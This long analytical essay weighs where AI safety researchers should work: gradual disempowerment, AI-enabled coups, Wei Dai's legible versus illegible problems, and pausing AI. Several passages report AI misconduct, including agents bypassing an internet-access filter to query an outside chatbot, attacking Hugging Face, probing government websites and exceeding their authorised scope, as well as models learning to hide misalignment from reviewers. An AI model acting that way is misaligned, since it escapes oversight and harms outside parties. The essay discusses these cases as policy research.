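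Few people specialise in space governance, so a researcher would not have to persuade many experts that AI changes the subject. Persuading governments would be harder, because the country with the best rockets has the least reason to accept limits. A conditional rule is also useful only if other countries can still enforce it when the condition is met.

### Why institutions have served people so far

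In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a research paper with the same title as Fenwick's career profile, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make an argument that does not depend on an explosion in technology. They observe that people influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but also because institutions cannot function without them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society has always had it.

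Companies need people both as customers and as workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. If AI does the work more cheaply, most people lose their wages, and with them most of their spending power. Competition pushes each company to replace workers with AI, because it can copy an AI worker at will and currently owes no payroll tax or minimum wage for it. People then have less reason to learn skills that AI may soon replace, which makes AI more likely to replace those people.

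In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer from dividends or state payments but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities in a very wealthy economy.

The paper applies evolutionary theory to culture, treating ideas and practices as competitors that spread from person to person. Many harmful ideas have spread this way, but an ideology that destroyed its followers usually disappeared with them. AI systems can now produce and pass on ideas too, so a harmful idea might eventually spread without depending on the survival of any human community. The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing became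 training data, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm and is weak evidence for a change in how culture evolves, but it shows that a pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily.

There is more historical evidence for the argument about the state. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers encouraged states to fund schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. If its police and soldiers were also automated, there would be nobody to refuse an unlawful order. The comparison with oil states does not prove that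 democracy would fail. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, although it was already one when it found the oil. If that order matters, then it also matters how strong a country's institutions are before AI replaces most workers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between these systems can spread damage as well as correct it. Governments may regulate companies and voters may restrain governments, but a company that profits from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying for weaker rules and on advertising that makes replacement seem normal, which lets it replace more people.

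Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. That protects people's spending, but voters lose leverage over the government because it no longer needs their taxes, while they now depend on its payments. If the government also restricts AI-generated persuasion to protect public debate, it gains power over what voters hear. This can happen without anyone intending it or any AI system seeking power, because companies, officials and consumers are each just responding to their immediate incentives.

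### Whether solving alignment would prevent it

Critics in the online discussion of the paper mostly accepted that ordinary people could lose influence, but doubted that every human would. They argued that an AI-run company would still have shareholders, who could spend the profits as they liked. Powerful people want to stay powerful, they said, and anyone worried about losing control could ask an aligned AI how to keep it. They thought it more likely that a few humans would end up with most of the power or, if alignment failed, that misaligned AI would seize it. One critic asked for a story, even a caricature, in which each step was plausible and no human kept any power.

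*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique, accepts that humans will stop earning wages but calls the economic argument "unconvincing as stated". It finds the argument more plausible if AI systems are moderately misaligned but do not seek power.

The paper says that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough. In the discussion, one of its authors conceded that it might be enough, and that the paper should perhaps have covered human power grabs, but doubted that aligned AI would make it easy for rivals to stop racing one another. A defender of the paper gave the example of two competing organisations. The first tells its AI to make the organisation as powerful as possible. The second gives the same instruction but adds that its human leaders must stay in charge. If the extra condition slows the second organisation down, the first will overtake it, and the surviving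 organisation will be the one without humans in charge.

A critic answered that an aligned AI could compete just as hard for the second organisation, whose leaders would only have to decide how to use the gains. Keeping people alive would cost little, since feeding everyone takes around 1% of world output today. The second organisation might lose a month making sure its AI was aligned, but only once. The defender thought the delay would recur, because each new system would need expensive checks that a reckless competitor could always skip.

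This disagreement is probably the most important one, because a burden that recurs with every new system can eventually remove the people who bear it, while a one-time burden only leaves them somewhat weaker. Neither side has much evidence, because no organisation has yet handed all its decisions to AI. Developers run checks on each new model, which suggests that the burden currently recurs, but better methods could reduce it.

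Proponents of the move also questioned who AI would be aligned with. Organisations build and run most AI, and the interests of a company or ministry may match people's interests less closely than they seem to. Even prime ministers and chief executives spend much of their time serving the institutions they nominally direct. A critic replied that board members and officials would still notice if a reform threatened their own position. That does not protect anyone else, though it may protect the board members.

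The objection therefore weakens the claim that gradual disempowerment is a distinct danger more than the case for institutional research. If a handful of shareholders or officials controlled everything, most people would have lost their influence, and better alignment would not restore it. A researcher persuaded by the critics should work on preventing coups or spreading ownership rather than on keeping AI from displacing humans altogether. She has a reason to return to loss-of-control work only if she thinks misaligned AI is the most likely to end up in control.

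Matthew Barnett, commenting on the paper in January 2025, suggested that disempowerment could even be good if it were gradual and peaceful. Groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and few people regret that the aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution. Kulveit and colleagues cite the same history as a warning. English landowners started from a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs, which suggests that owning shares may not protect people when technology changes quickly. But the landowners lost power to other humans, in an economy that still needed human work, so Barnett's comparison fits the paper's milder outcome much better than the one in which people cannot afford necessities.

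### Critch's ranking and Nguyen's list

In 2020 Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, ranked areas of AI research for people who wanted to prevent human extinction. He scored each area separately on how helpful progress in it would be, how much a researcher would learn from it, and how neglected it was. This let him recommend a field as training without claiming that its results mattered much. For example, he thought research on keeping models reliable in unfamiliar situations was good preparation for safety work. But he expected companies to release a system as soon as it was reliable enough, so better methods would mainly lead to earlier releases.

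Critch rated accountability and computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, much more highly. He put computational social choice far above multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn in a shared environment, even though both concern groups. He feared that giving everyone an AI that faithfully served them would amplify their conflicts and make society too complicated for anyone to follow. He therefore wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start, by making them transparent and visibly fair and beneficial.

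One critic agreed that institutions needed to improve but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. Another pointed out that demands for accountability are often harmful, as when established companies shape regulations to keep out competitors. Critch replied that even imperfect rules, such as the European Union's data protection law, start a process by which the public can limit what companies build.

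The concerns behind his ranking have lasted, often under other names. His 2023 taxonomy with Stuart Russell describes a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with one another and no longer have any commercial reason to protect people. By 2024, as Kulveit and colleagues report, Critch was working on AI for health care. He saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, far higher than most of the arguments here require. Social choice has returned in the debate over digital minds, where MacAskill and Moorhouse note that giving each copy of an AI system one vote would hand most political power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. The first critic's doubt has also held up fairly well, since Kulveit and colleagues call for help from economics, political science and anthropology.

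Chi Nguyen's 2024 list of work other than keeping AI under human control went further by including work for cases where control fails. An AI system that escaped control might do less damage if its goals were easy to satisfy, since it would have less reason to fight other civilisations over resources. Nguyen also proposed making AI systems wiser, meaning more careful in moral and philosophical reasoning, but was unsure whether this would help or harm if humans lost control. The list was a quick summary, and Nguyen warned that some of its subjects were extremely confusing. But it included experiments that a machine-learning researcher could run, such as measuring how willing current models are to take risks, then testing whether training could change this in situations the training had not covered.

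### Projects that people have carried out

An important question gives a researcher a reason to switch only if she can do something about it. If nobody can name a project, tractability is close to zero, and neglectedness cannot make up for that. Forethought's *Our research* lists 82 pieces of work, several of which identify something a company or government could do about a grand challenge.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could replace the supporters that anyone overthrowing a government has always needed, or give a few officials exclusive access to much better planning and cyber weapons. It recommends that AI companies enforce rules against misuse, audit systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several groups of stakeholders, and that governments buy AI for critical functions from more than one independent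 provider. In a related piece, Stefan Torges deals with military and intelligence uses that companies cannot police and legislatures can hardly see. His proposals include legal limits on AI in government and stronger oversight of one branch by another. A legislator could draft a bill from these recommendations, but it would be much harder to find out whether the bill had made a coup less likely.

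*Risk-Averse AIs*, by Elliott Thornley and MacAskill, is about the attitude to risk that Nguyen had wanted to measure. It proposes training AI systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a misaligned system has a 10% chance of gaining 1,000 units by rebelling and otherwise gets nothing. If it values every unit equally, people would have to offer it more than 100 units to cooperate. If the value it places on resources rises with their square root, more than 10 units is enough, because √10 equals 0.1 × √1,000. The plan works only if training can instil this attitude in a system whose other goals have gone wrong, and if the system trusts people to deliver what they offer. This is loss-of-control work, although it came from an organisation known for institutional questions.

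Work on space governance has also become more specific since the general warning of 2025. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Moorhouse distinguish between taking scarce assets, such as the best lunar sites, and shooting down rivals' rockets at launch. They put the chance that growth in space gives the first mover a large but recoverable lead at about 85%, and the chance that it makes a decisive advantage possible at about 5%. These estimates are judgements, and other researchers might reach different ones, but they still help someone choosing a project. A recoverable lead leaves time to respond, while a 5% chance of permanent dominance may be enough to justify work on a treaty.

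Kulveit and colleagues suggest recording AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make with little human involvement. They also propose tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. An economist or political scientist could begin on any of these with existing data. The measurements would show a trend, but not how far it could go before people lost the power to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues list that threshold as an open question, and they say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

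## The case that solving visible problems can leave hidden ones worse

Advocates of institutional research mostly accept that loss-of-control work is useful, and argue only that one more researcher would do more good elsewhere. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, thinks some safety work may do harm. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he argues that solving the problems company leaders can see may lead them to release powerful AI sooner, while the problems they cannot see remain unsolved.

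### The argument step by step

A visible safety problem, which Dai calls legible, is one that the company leaders and policymakers who decide on releases can readily understand. A hidden problem, which Dai calls illegible, is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Visibility is a matter of degree, but Dai treats it as all or nothing to keep the argument simple.

Dai's first premise is that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or to let others deploy it, while a problem they can see looks unsolved. A commenter on the post called this the halt assumption. If it is true, solving a visible problem removes a reason to wait, and deployment comes sooner. Researchers then have less time to work on the hidden problems, which don't delay deployment. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems may do little to reduce existential risk and may even increase it, as he thinks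 happens with research that makes AI more capable.

Making a hidden problem visible has the opposite effect. Dai considers it almost as good as solving the problem, because leaders who come to understand the problem will wait for a solution. He rates it above trying to solve a hidden problem directly, because such attempts are unlikely to succeed and developers may never adopt a solution to a problem they don't recognise. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post, he asked for more philosophers to explain such problems to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public.

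On this view, working on a hidden problem can be valuable until someone has explained it well enough for leaders to take it seriously. After that, solving it may do harm if other hidden problems remain, and Dai thinks researchers should move on. One commenter objected that problems become visible gradually, and that working on a half-understood problem is often a good way to explain it.

Dai thought of the argument while trying to work out why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers in AI safety, and he realised that he wanted them to work on hidden problems in particular. In the discussion under the post, he also criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns the public about AI takeover, for relying too heavily on that one danger. He argued that if someone made a breakthrough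 in alignment, the public would see no further reason to hold AI back, even though other problems remained.

### Examples of hidden problems

Visible problems are easy to name. Most AI companies would hold back a model that said it wanted to cause human extinction, or that helped anyone who asked to build a biological weapon. Dai was reluctant to give examples of hidden problems, because people who don't see why a problem matters tend to dismiss it. After several readers asked for examples, he published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), a list of problems he had spent years trying to explain.

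Many of the hidden problems are philosophical, such as open questions in decision theory and in metaethics, which asks what moral claims mean and whether any are true. Others concern people. AI might give someone power over a space colony or a vast virtual world, and that power could corrupt their values or reveal that those values were never good. AI systems might also manipulate people without anyone intending it. Dai worries that AI systems could coordinate so well that organisations would keep gaining from growth, which would concentrate resources and power.

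If any of many separate problems could ruin the future, solving most of them achieves little until someone solves the rest. A short pause in AI development might then help surprisingly little, and each extra year of a long pause could help more than the one before.

Dai says that some of these problems have become more visible over the years, perhaps partly because of his efforts, but he doesn't name them. He says that one problem, whether AI systems will be competent at philosophy, is still largely hidden. Concentration of power has probably become more visible, since 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list in the same year. Visibility also depends on the audience. A commenter noted that gradual disempowerment seems obvious to some readers, while others think it would not be a problem if alignment were solved.

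Dai's division therefore differs from the one between loss of control and institutions. His list includes difficulties with corrigibility (whether an AI system lets people correct it) and with "provable" safety, which both belong to loss-of-control work. Someone who accepts his argument could stay in that field and move to a problem that company leaders have not noticed.

### A toy model

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the halt assumption. Suppose researchers have a 3% chance each year of solving a hidden problem, so their chance of solving it within t years is 1 − 0.97^t. Suppose also that there is one visible problem, and that the future goes well only if researchers solve both before deployment.

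If leaders wait to deploy until the visible problem is solved, they deploy in year 10 without extra work on it. Extra work lets them deploy in year 8, which leaves two fewer years to solve the hidden problem. If leaders don't wait, they deploy in year 8 either way, and the extra work raises the chance of solving the visible problem in time from 60% to 90%.

| | Chance of solving both without extra work on the visible problem | Chance with extra work |
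|---|---|---|
| Leaders wait for the visible problem | 26% | 22% |
| Leaders deploy in year 8 regardless | 60% × 22% = 13% | 90% × 22% = 19% |

The same work does harm in the first case and good in the second. If you are unsure which case you are in, the expected harm equals the expected good when there is about a 58% chance that leaders wait.

That threshold depends heavily on the assumption that solving only one problem is worthless. If solving only the visible problem were worth half as much as solving both, the work would do harm on balance only if leaders were at least 89% likely to wait. Someone who thinks AI takeover would be a disaster whatever else happens should therefore want strong evidence that leaders would wait before giving up work on preventing a takeover.

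The model also separates Dai's warning about visible problems from his advice to make hidden ones visible. If leaders always wait for solutions to visible problems, making the hidden problem visible guarantees that they won't deploy until both are solved. But at 3% a year, solving the hidden problem would take 33 years on average, far longer than the extra two years in the table. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai thinks several problems may need that long. Protecting the welfare of AI systems may require an understanding of consciousness, for example, and he doubts that people can reduce every such risk to an acceptable level without a pause of perhaps several decades. He worries that a movement to solve these problems would make people overconfident if it did not admit this early on.

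If leaders deploy in year 8 regardless, making the hidden problem visible can still help by attracting researchers. If this doubled the yearly chance of solving the hidden problem to 6%, the chance of solving both problems would rise from 13% to 23%, compared with 19% from extra work on the visible problem. The doubling is a guess, but the example shows that Dai's advice could be right even if the halt assumption is false.

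### Whether AI companies wait

The commenter who named the halt assumption was sceptical of it. Alignment problems plainly remained unsolved in 2025, yet powerful decision-makers were not moving to stop AI development. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another commenter expected competition to make companies deploy a system even if researchers had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe.

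When a commenter pointed out that software companies often release products with known faults, Dai replied that his argument still applied to whichever safety problems are likely to delay deployment. This narrower argument is easier to defend but covers much less research. For example, a commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would delay a model because its specification was poor. If that is right, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon without Carlsmith's work on the specification, but with a worse specification, so Dai's narrower argument gives no reason to object to that work.

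OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives the halt assumption some support. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused deployment-focused training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" risk level for cyber capability in its safety framework. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

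OpenAI announced a wider pause later that month, after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with their evaluation and use with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, and reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

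In each case, a fault that any executive could understand delayed the work. A researcher who found a reliable way to keep agents within their authorised scope might therefore bring forward the release of GPT-6.1 Astra or its successor without any progress on the hidden problems. The researcher with two job offers would face this objection if she joined the technical safety team to work on why agents exceed their authority. But the completed pauses lasted only weeks, and in the toy model two extra weeks raise the chance of solving the hidden problem by about a tenth of a percentage point.

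Anthropic's decisions are harder to reconcile with the halt assumption. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an analysis of the new policy, objects that models no longer have to pass any gate before release, and that the company plans to keep pace with rivals even if a release would be unsafe. Anthropic's stated reason is that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to put protections in place while others continued without them.

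The employee who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, giving a personal view, described a problem the company could clearly see. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed theft of Anthropic's models once they reached certain capabilities, and the company's leaders thought the models could well reach them within two years. The employee saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that it amounted to a pause. Anthropic changed the policy instead. The pledge had always been weaker than many people believed, since Anthropic could revise it and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments.

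Even without the pledge, Anthropic stopped some work after its own models broke into other organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

AI companies thus seem willing to wait weeks, and perhaps months, when a fault has already harmed someone or shown up clearly in tests, but much less willing to wait years for a problem they merely acknowledge. A pause at one company also doesn't determine when very capable AI arrives. Two days after OpenAI was reported to have shelved its model, Google announced a new one (*Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 9to5Google, 2026). Unless the leading developers agree to slow down together, the least patient developer will largely set the date. A few months of events cannot establish a probability,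 but they make it hard to believe that the industry will probably wait two years for a visible problem to be solved.

### Whether visible work helps or harms hidden problems

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, commented on Dai's post that the methods people use on visible problems often make the hidden problems themselves worse. This objection does not depend on what leaders do, and he said he was not very worried that work on visible problems would give people unfounded confidence. His main example of such a method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely.

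*Counterarguing johnswentworth on RL from human feedback* tries to reconstruct his reasoning. RLHF rewards whatever looks good to the reviewers, so a misaligned model might learn to conceal its misalignment. Researchers would then have more trouble finding the fault, even if they suspected it was there. The post replies that whether models learn to deceive their reviewers is an empirical question.

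Even a modest effect of this kind could matter. Suppose work on the visible problem lowers the yearly chance of solving the hidden one from 3% to 2%. If leaders deploy in year 8 regardless, the chance of solving both is 13%, so the harm cancels almost all the benefit.

Wentworth distrusted Dai's own version of the argument because it means people should avoid doing something good in case others respond badly. Dai answered that the usual case against making AI more capable has the same form, since a capable system does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth thought the two cases differed because capabilities research directly builds the dangerous thing. Wentworth's argument is stronger. Safety work makes a system less dangerous unless the response to it outweighs the benefit, so anyone who calls the work harmful has to show that the response is that large.

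Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, thinks work on visible problems can help with hidden ones. He expected RLHF to fail for systems whose actions people could not evaluate, and wanted to develop methods that would still work for such systems, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Those methods also train a model on expensive human judgements, so researchers first had to get RLHF, the simpler version, working. Building it would also show which of the predicted failures were real. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought the basic approach was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper difficulties.

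In the toy model, this benefit would not have to be large. Suppose leaders wait, and work on the visible problem brings deployment forward from year 10 to year 8. The loss disappears if the same work raises the yearly chance of solving the hidden problem from 3% to about 3.7% from the start.

Christiano also makes a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI closer by only a few days, partly because other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway. A critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success advanced AI capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of research investment. Christiano attributed that success mainly to a conversational design and easy public access, and thought that training the model on examples of good dialogue would have worked about as well as RLHF. Neither can observe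 what would have happened without RLHF, but if Christiano is right about a few days, the loss on the hidden problem in the toy model is only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

Dai anticipated Christiano's argument. He would ask Christiano whether some problems are even less visible than supervising very capable AI, and also safer and more valuable to work on. This reply is strongest for problems that have little to do with training methods. Experience with RLHF may well help someone supervise a system more capable than its reviewers, but it is unlikely to reveal what happens to people's values when AI gives them enormous power.

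### Whether obscurity indicates importance

The commenter who doubted the halt assumption also wondered whether hidden problems are usually important. If visible problems tend to be the important ones, Dai's post could draw scarce researchers away from urgent work and into fruitless speculation. The commenter suspected that people had neglected many of these problems for good reason, and asked for an example of a problem that once seemed obscure and is now obviously important. A reader of Dai's list proposed recording how long people had tried to describe how each problem could lead to catastrophe, reasoning that the longer they failed, the more likely it was that leaving the problem unsolved would do no great harm.

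That test is sensible, but it favours dangers that end in a recognisable disaster. A society could adopt a mistaken view of which digital minds can suffer and act on it for centuries without anyone living through what they would call a catastrophe.

Dai's argument requires at least one important hidden problem that people could solve, or explain, in the time available, but hidden problems don't have to be more important than visible ones on average. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* (2026), an interview with Dai, introduces illegible problems as crucially important issues that almost nobody has noticed. This makes importance part of the definition, so someone still has to show that a particular obscure problem is important enough to qualify.

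Dai also compares problems that are equally tractable, but visible ones are often easier to work on. A commenter argued that the best time for safety research is just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can demonstrate a problem in a real system and test solutions on it. By then the problem is likely to be visible to leaders, so people who followed Dai's argument would have less reason to work on it just when they could make the most progress.

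Another commenter thought that many safety researchers already reason much as Dai does but disagree with him about which problems are hidden. On this commenter's reading of a 2023 talk, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris looks for problems that AI companies are not yet working on but will recognise by the time they are about to deploy transformative AI (AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did). If he solves one early, the solution is ready when the companies want it. Researchers who take this approach expect many technical problems to become obvious as AI improves, so they put little effort into persuading people. The incidents of 2026 support that expectation for agents that exceed their authority, because executives could hardly miss an attack on another company. It is much harder to imagine an incident that would show executives they were wrong about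 consciousness or metaethics before they acted on the mistake.

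## The case for buying time instead of funding more research

If some hidden problems need decades of work, as Dai suspects, adding a few researchers may help less than gaining a few more decades to work on them. Michael Dickens reaches roughly that conclusion in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025). By post-alignment problems (which he called "non-alignment problems" until March 2026), he means the ways AI could stop sentient life from realising its potential even if people had solved alignment. His list includes misuse, the welfare of animals and of AI systems, gradual disempowerment, permanent mass unemployment, malevolent people in power and moral error.

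People who worry about these problems usually write a research agenda, work on some of the questions and fund others to do the same. Dickens thinks they take for granted that research is the right response. Dickens also thinks research will fail if transformative AI arrives within ten years.

### Why Dickens expects research to fail

He has two reasons. The first is that nobody working on these problems can tell how much progress they have made or how much work remains. He can think of similar philosophical problems on which people have made very little progress in 300 years, so he doesn't expect much in the next ten. The second is that there are several problems, and failing at just one could ruin the future. Most research addresses only one of them. Researchers might get lucky with one major problem, but he thinks they are extremely unlikely to solve them all.

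The first reason fits only part of his list. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* thought that it applied to moral error and the philosophical side of AI welfare, but that people could solve most of the other problems. Getting developers to make models care about animals, for example, is mainly a governance problem. Forethought's recommendations on AI-enabled coups support the commenter's view, since a legislature could adopt them without settling any long-standing philosophical question. But somebody would still have to persuade the legislature, and more research may not do that.

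### The arithmetic of needing every solution

Dickens gives no numbers for his second reason, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose there are five independent problems, and people have a 30% chance of solving each before transformative AI arrives. Their chance of solving all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Even a remarkably successful research programme that raised the chance for one problem from 30% to 40% would raise the chance of solving all five only to 0.32%.

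The result changes a great deal if the problems are correlated. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that governments become much better at taking advice and acting on it, in which case people have a 90% chance of solving each problem. Otherwise they have a 10% chance. The average for each problem is still 30%, but the chance of solving all five is now

0.25 × 0.9⁵ + 0.75 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 15%

That is about 60 times higher than before. Research on how governments make decisions would then help with every problem. Correlation therefore weakens the case against research, but it also supports Dickens's preference for work that helps with everything.

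A commenter on Dickens's follow-up essay, *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, treated almost the whole list as one problem. The commenter argued that if people could align a superintelligence with what someone would want after full reflection, it would deal with animals, unemployment and the rest as that person wished. The remaining problem would be a political struggle over whose wishes it followed, which the commenter compared to a very high-stakes election. Dickens found most of this reasonable but saw basically no chance that good people would win such a struggle, so he thought combining the problems left a single one that people would almost certainly fail to solve.

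The value of solving only some of the problems matters as much as correlation. If each problem people solve secures a fifth of the future's possible value, they can expect 30% of that value. Raising the chance of solving one problem from 30% to 40% then adds two percentage points to the expected value, regardless of the other four. That is about 25 times the gain if people need to solve all five. If any three solutions were enough, the chance of success would be 16% at the original 30% chances.

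Dickens says only that a single failure *could* be catastrophic, but the 0.24% figure requires that it *would* be. A dictatorship that nobody can overthrow might well ruin everything else, but mass unemployment would be much less likely to do so if governments shared the wealth. His list probably contains some problems of each kind, so research on single problems looks better than the first calculation suggests.

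### What a pause would add

Dickens considers four alternatives to direct research, two of which rely on help from advanced AI. A third is research on which approach to take, such as his own essay. He would like people to look for approaches he has missed, but he thinks such research soon stops being useful because people eventually have to choose a strategy and pursue it.

He prefers pausing frontier AI development until people know how to solve these problems and alignment. He accepts the usual objections that a worldwide pause is hard to achieve and that a partial one may be worse than none. A pause would help with every problem at once by giving people more time. In the example with five independent problems, a 30% chance over ten years corresponds to about 3.5% a year. If researchers kept working at the same rate during a pause, their chances would rise as follows.

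| Time added by the pause | Chance of solving each problem | Chance of solving all five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.24% |
| 1 year | 32% | 0.36% |
| 10 years | 51% | 3.5% |
| 30 years | 76% | 25% |

Suppose a group could either double the research on one problem for ten years or campaign for a ten-year pause. Doubling the research would help that problem as much as ten extra years would. If people need all five solutions, the campaign is better if it raises the chance of a pause by more than about 5 percentage points. If each solution has separate value, the threshold is 20 points. The case for campaigning therefore depends heavily on how many of the problems people must solve.

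In the follow-up, Dickens similarly concedes that if AI-enabled totalitarianism were the only danger, working on it directly might be better than campaigning for a pause. He also isn't sure that campaigning is the most cost-effective choice, but he thinks nothing else looks clearly better. He complains that research agendas on these problems rarely mention a pause, even to reject it.

Some readers gave reasons to reject or doubt the case for buying time. One commenter on the follow-up suggested building AI that refuses to help with power grabs but lets people change its values through a legitimate process in which many parties must agree. Society could then correct its mistakes over time without a pause, though this commenter still favoured pausing or slowing down. Dickens doubted that anyone knew how to build such a system, and feared that a small error in its permanent values could never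 be undone. Another commenter thought that humanity was heading for extinction from causes other than AI and needed new technology to avoid it, and that a long pause could therefore be fatal.

### Who would use the time

Dickens thinks the case for a pause is in one respect stronger for post-alignment problems than for alignment. AI companies are already working on alignment, so anyone who expects them to succeed has less reason to want a pause. He sees almost no company work on post-alignment problems, apart from what he calls a weak effort by Anthropic on a few, such as AI welfare.

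Another weakness in the case is that people might not use the time. Most people care little about the welfare of AI systems or wild animals, and Dickens thinks an aligned superintelligence might deal with such questions better than humans would, even if nobody directed it to. A commenter on the LessWrong copy observed that at least half a dozen companies and a dozen governments could each afford to hire 10,000 philosophers, social scientists and other scholars to work on these problems, and that none had. A pause alone would not give them a new reason to do so.

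The table assumes that researchers keep working. If half of them left to campaign and won a ten-year pause, the remaining half would have twice as long to do the work, and the chance of solving each problem would return to about 30%. A pause would be more valuable if it attracted new researchers, but it would add nothing if nobody worked during it. Campaigners therefore need some people to stay in research, even if research alone has little chance of succeeding in time.

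Someone deciding what to do next also has to consider what she can change. Tax Geek, a commenter on Dickens's essay, generally agreed with him and wanted a global pause, but had no idea how to help bring one about. Tax Geek had some idea how to reduce the inequality and concentration of power that AI might cause, and so kept researching that. The researcher with two job offers could reason the same way, since she has spent years learning to do research and may have no particular talent for persuading government officials.

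A commenter on the follow-up said they also lacked this talent. They had no degree in machine learning and had thought themselves wholly unsuited to politics, but they lobbied anyway. They reported that a member of Congress now quietly supported a ban on superintelligence, that a state legislator had introduced an AI transparency bill at their request, and that more than 50 other people were due to lobby senators on the same day. These are one campaigner's claims, and a transparency bill is far from a global pause, but they suggest that Tax Geek may have given up on lobbying too early.

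### How feasible a slowdown looks in late 2026

Dickens doubted in 2025 that a pause was achievable. In 2026 many people inside the AI companies began asking for ways to slow down. On 28 July employees of several companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Simon Willison, who quoted the letter on his weblog, counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories asked for international work on those tools but did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted.

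Such tools matter because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt.

In September, Amodei went further and argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models now so that work on preventing risks can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). President Trump rejected the idea two days later, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). Garekar explained that Trump saw AI as a contest with China, and that Congress was divided and inactive (*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

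The fear that China would catch up may be exaggerated for a short slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies released new models later, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the gap might hardly shrink. Limits on computing power or on automated research would use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. This is encouraging for a slowdown of months, but a ten-year pause would far outlast that lead, so it would almost certainly need China's agreement.

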